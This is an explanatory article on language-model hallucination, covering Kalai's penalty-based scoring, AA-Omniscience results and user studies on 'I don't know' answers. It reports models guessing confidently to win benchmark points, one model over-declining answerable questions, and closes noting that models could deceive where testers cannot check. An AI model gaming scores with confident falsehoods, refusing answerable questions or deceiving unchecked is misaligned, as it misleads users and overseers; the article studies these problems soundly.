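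Penalties make these borderline decisions more important. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) present a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, and they cite Kalai's argument as a reason for it. They instruct the grading model to accept "Outstanding Paper" when the full answer is "Outstanding Paper Award", but to mark "1.5" wrong when the answer is software version "1.5.0". Marking an answer wrong instead of right lowers the score by one point on an ordinary benchmark and by two on this test. The test also has a fourth category, "partially correct", which scores zero. Law, medicine and software would each need their own rules about how exact an answer has to be.

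### Have leaderboards changed?

The original AA-Omniscience had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and business. Its main score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, as a percentage of all questions. The prompt tells the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than being wrong, but not how much better, so the rubric is only partly open.

When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this flaw, though no real model abstained nearly that often, and they suggest that a later version could reduce the penalty to half a point. That would lower the confidence threshold from 50% to 33%, further from the 75% and 90% that Kalai and colleagues give as examples. Stating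 the penalty would make the choice of penalty less contentious.

The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is not the share of all answers that are false, but the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to answer correctly:

wrong / (wrong + partially correct + abstained)

By this measure, o4-mini's rate on SimpleQA would be 75/76, or 99%, and gpt-5-thinking-mini's would be 26/78, or 33%. The rate describes what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, so it can rise even as the model makes fewer errors. For example, a model with 40% right answers, 30% wrong answers and 30% abstentions has a rate of 50%. If it improves to 80% right, 12% wrong and 8% abstentions, its rate rises to 60%, though it makes fewer than half as many errors.

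Scores have risen a great deal since the launch. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version without the questions that had become too easy, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54. Claude Opus 5.5 has 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 has 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its net score implies that it gets about 22% of all questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% together imply an accuracy of about 59% and an error rate of only 5%. So among the best current models, as with the two small ones from OpenAI, the winner depends on whether errors are penalized. Part of the rise comes from models' greater knowledge. The best accuracy at launch was 39%, and the effect of the scoring can't be separated from that of better models using these figures.

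AA-Omniscience is a new test, whereas Kalai wants to change the established ones. A better sign of change is that Artificial Analysis now includes both parts of the Omniscience results in the Intelligence Index, its overall ranking of models. Accuracy makes up 10% of the index, and the hallucination rate, subtracted from 100%, makes up another 5%. For a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results, an extra guess would improve this part of the index only if it were nearly 60% likely to be right. The formula works less well for a model like Fable 5.1. If it correctly answered some of the questions it now declines, this part of its score would hardly change. Its accuracy would rise, but so would its hallucination rate, because its errors would make up a larger share of the questions it didn't get right.

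Most of the index has not moved in this direction. Four tests that together make up 45% of it still use pass/fail scoring, which gives zero for both a wrong answer and an abstention. One of the four is a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, which was in Kalai's survey. Some of the company's newer tests are stricter about errors. For example, a legal test that is not part of the index gives no credit for a document that contains a material hallucination, even if everything else in it is right. This discourages a model from adding inventions to good work, but it gives a model that has no good answer little reason to abstain. The largest test of office work in the index lets models give up on a task, but the instructions tell them to do so only if the task is impossible, and not "to escape difficulty".

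## Why does Kalai think honesty about uncertainty matters, and would users accept it?

Kalai thinks a confident falsehood is worse than an omission, and on his slides he calls it a "humility failure". Someone who gets an "I don't know" from a chatbot can look for the answer elsewhere, but someone who gets an invented answer has no obvious reason to keep looking. In OpenAI's blog post, Kalai and colleagues write that "errors are worse than abstentions" and cite the company's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, under which a model should express doubt or ask for clarification rather than give confident information that may be wrong. A benchmark that scores errors and abstentions equally therefore conflicts with OpenAI's own standards.

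One example of harm in the March 2026 lecture came from the law. Horokh and Rizzo record in their notes that models have invented court cases and misrepresented the law. They cite a July 2025 New York Times story about a judge who fined lawyers representing the founder of MyPillow, a bedding company, over a court filing with errors traced to AI. A lawyer who gets IDK from a chatbot has to spend time searching for a real precedent, but IDK doesn't mislead a court.

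Kalai also treats medical errors as a safety hazard. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, reports that OpenAI's speech recognition system Whisper put misleading, made-up text into transcripts of medical conversations. A doctor who sees a gap in a transcript can ask the patient again, but may not notice an invented sentence because it looks like the rest of the text.

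How much an error matters also depends on what the answer is for, as in Kalai's example of the hospital patient's birthday. The same question about a birthday could come up in small talk or in a hospital, so a model can't always tell the stakes from the wording. A hospital that tolerated at most one error per hundred answers would want a confidence threshold of 99%, and Kalai's scoring rule would then deduct 99 points for each error.

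Chatbots that always answer may also make people less willing to admit what they don't know, though this harm isn't part of Kalai's case. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants were free to decline a question, but almost none did once they could ask an AI system for advice. The same happened in a study of 310 people where all the AI responses were wrong.

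### Why not wait for better models?

Kalai argues that developers shouldn't wait for perfect accuracy to eliminate hallucination, because some real questions have no answer that a model could find and others are too ambiguous to answer without asking what the user means. Some models are already close to 100% accuracy on simple tests, but even a model that was right 99% of the time would give 10,000 false answers per million questions if it never abstained, and users couldn't tell which ones were false.

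Kalai also doesn't think that humility requires a large model. In the blog post, he and his colleagues say that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. For example, a model has to store everyone's birthday to answer birthday questions accurately, but to be calibrated it only has to treat all 365 dates as equally likely when it has no information about someone.

On his slides, Kalai challenges academics to build a tiny model that doesn't hallucinate. The challenge suits universities, which can rarely afford to train large models. A program that always answered "I don't know" would technically meet it, so the challenge is only interesting if the model also answers a useful number of questions. The hard part would be handling questions on which the model has some knowledge but not enough to answer correctly.

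Kalai also wants models to express uncertainty more precisely than "I don't know", with phrases such as "I would guess". When asked about his dissertation, GPT-4o could have answered that it would guess Carnegie Mellon, around 2002, but didn't know the title. That would have been nearly right, and more useful than just "I don't know". It would also be harder to score, because a grader would have to decide whether to count a wrong answer as an error when the model had labeled it a guess.

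Models give different reasons even for plain abstentions. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) analyses 44 of them and finds that some cite limited resources and others the difficulty of the problem. In one case, a model working on a logic puzzle output IDK instead of guessing after finding that its hypothesis led to a contradiction. That explanation is more useful to a user than IDK alone.

### Would users abandon a chatbot that abstains?

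The best-known objection to the 2025 paper is that its remedy would drive users away. The researcher Wei Xing raised it in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. According to Science Norway's *Why does AI keep making things up that aren't true?*, Xing used data from the paper to argue that a chatbot might begin about a third of its responses with "I don't know". Xing wrote that users accustomed to confident answers "would likely abandon such systems rapidly".

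The paper's data are a weak basis for that figure. The singleton rate predicts how often a base model will be wrong about one kind of arbitrary fact, and the 20% that Kalai and his co-authors give for birthdays is a hypothetical example. Neither measures how often people ask a chatbot something it can't answer. The 52% abstention rate of gpt-5-thinking-mini was measured, but on a test where the model was seldom right. If the model abstained at that rate on questions of this kind and never on anything else, such questions would have to make up nearly two-thirds of all requests before it abstained on a third. Many people ask for help with an email or a piece of code, and "I don't know" is seldom a natural response to those requests.

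A third is more plausible for specialist questions. The top model on the October 2026 version of AA-Omniscience declined or only partly answered about 36% of the questions, though that test leaves out questions that have become too easy.

The other reply to Xing is that the threshold can vary with the stakes. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions, a well-calibrated model is 95% sure of each answer on 700, 60% sure on 200 and 20% sure on 100.

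| Confidence threshold | Share of questions it declines | Share it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 10% | 11.5% |
| 75% | 30% | 3.5% |

At a threshold of 75%, this model abstains nearly as often as Xing feared, but it makes less than a fifth as many errors as it would if it always answered. For casual use, a developer could choose a threshold of 50%, and the model would decline only one question in ten. Some evidence suggests that models can respond to such penalties. *Honesty over Accuracy* gives an example in which a model answered wrongly 62.5% of the time when there was no penalty for errors, and 4.7% of the time when the penalty was 1.

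This reply answers the claim that Kalai's proposal would force every chatbot to abstain constantly, but it doesn't remove the commercial pressure behind Xing's objection. A company competing for casual users may well choose a low threshold.

Erik Velldal, a professor of informatics at the University of Oslo, partly disagrees with Xing. Velldal told Science Norway that people want clear answers, "but not if they're wrong". Velldal would prefer a model to admit ignorance, but warned that one that declines too often to avoid being wrong isn't very useful. In one test, a Llama model had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it attempted, but wrongly declined 57% of the questions that had an answer. Kalai's scoring also discourages needless abstentions, because they forgo the points a correct answer would earn.

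Velldal also questions how an IDK option, which suits a question with one right answer, would work when someone asks for an essay or a summary of research. Such a text may contain fifty claims, and a model would have to decide which to leave out and which to mark as doubtful. Velldal credits most of the past year's improvement to the growing use of web searches and other tools alongside language models.

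Mark Steyvers, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, thinks models still abstain too rarely. In September 2025 he told Nature that OpenAI's progress amounted to "small steps that are good", but added, "I don't think we're anywhere near where we need to be" (reproduced in UC Irvine's *Can researchers stop AI making up citations?*, 2025). *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, disagrees with Xing on the commercial question, arguing that ChatGPT would be far more valuable if users could count on it to admit ignorance instead of giving false answers.

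### How people respond to uncertainty

None of these commentators offers data on users, but Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) do in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They showed 599 adults in the United States a series of 18 questions with prepared responses, some true and some hallucinated. In four of the five groups, 11% or 22% of the responses were abstentions, worded as "I'm unable to answer that question" or something close to it.

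Participants rated the true answers about 0.8 points more accurate than the hallucinations on a five-point scale, but they were more satisfied with hallucinations than with abstentions. Abstentions without a reason averaged about 1.2 out of 5 for satisfaction. Adding a reason, such as the system having found conflicting information, raised this to 1.9 when abstentions were rare, but made no significant difference when they were twice as common.

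This looks like good evidence for Xing, but the participants' overall ratings of the system, which covered trust, usefulness and intention to use it again, did not differ significantly between the groups. Only people who strongly disliked uncertainty gave higher ratings to the system that always answered, by about 0.4 points. So people can dislike an abstention without thinking less of the chatbot, at least over a session of about 17 minutes in which abstentions always made up less than a third of responses.

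The experiment's design also put abstention at a disadvantage, because Nahar and colleagues replaced equal numbers of true and false answers with abstentions, so half of the remaining answers were false in every group. Participants were therefore right not to rate the abstaining systems' answers as more accurate. A model that followed Kalai's scoring rule well would mostly withhold errors, and users might come to trust its remaining answers more, but it would take a longer study to find out whether they notice the difference.

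The preference for hallucinations over abstentions is the more worrying result for Kalai, because developers often use people's ratings in post-training. In an example from Nahar and colleagues, a user who asks for the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850 may suspect that the answer "State College" is wrong and still prefer it to an admission of low confidence. A model trained on ratings that reflect this preference could learn to guess even if every leaderboard adopted Kalai's scoring.

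Hedged answers may be a better compromise, but they work well only if the model hedges in the right places. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to every wrong answer and no right ones. Participants' acceptance of wrong answers fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of right answers hardly changed. The researchers also tried hedges based on the model's own uncertainty, 69% of which fell on wrong answers. Acceptance of the hedged wrong answers fell from 57% to 41%, which was not statistically significant, and acceptance of the right answers hedged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%. A model that hedges in the wrong places could therefore lead users to reject right answers.

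Kalai and his co-authors worried that stated probabilities would sound unnatural in conversation, but most participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because they seemed more exact. For straightforward questions, a label was often enough. One participant took "high confidence" to mean that the system had already double-checked its answer, which is a dangerous assumption because a model can be confident without having checked anything.

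### From hallucination to AI safety

At the MIT seminar on machine learning and cryptography in November 2025, Kalai asked cryptographers to help define alignment and design mechanisms with a theoretical justification. Cryptographers have experience defining vague terms. They can prove that a system is "secure" only after specifying what an attacker can do and what the attacker must not learn.

RESI, the institute Kalai co-founded, has much the same programme. According to its donation page, its founders have made vague ideas exact and put them to practical use before, notably in cryptography, and now want to do the same for AI safety. By "safe by design" they mean that researchers specify safety properties in advance and achieve them through mechanisms whose guarantees they can analyse before deployment. They contrast this with building a system first and testing it for safety problems afterwards.

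The statement doesn't mention hallucination, but Kalai himself sees hallucination as already a safety problem, because false medical information can hurt people. According to Georgia Tech, Kalai's co-author Vempala sees the work on hallucination as a small first step towards safer AI, and wants precise mathematical principles for keeping risk under control.

Behavioural calibration precisely defines one kind of honesty, and the open rubric has a proof behind it, so a reader could reasonably infer a closer connection. A hospital could require in advance that at least 99% of a model's answers be right, which is a safety property of the sort RESI has in mind. But the proof only shows which responses would earn the best expected score. It doesn't guarantee that training will produce a model that gives them, or that the model's confidence will be accurate. Developers would have to test the finished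 model to find out, which is the approach RESI hopes to improve on.

The scoring rule also deducts the same number of points for a deliberate falsehood as for an honest mistake. It would discourage deception on questions that testers can check, but it offers much less protection where they can't, and a definition of alignment would have to cover both.
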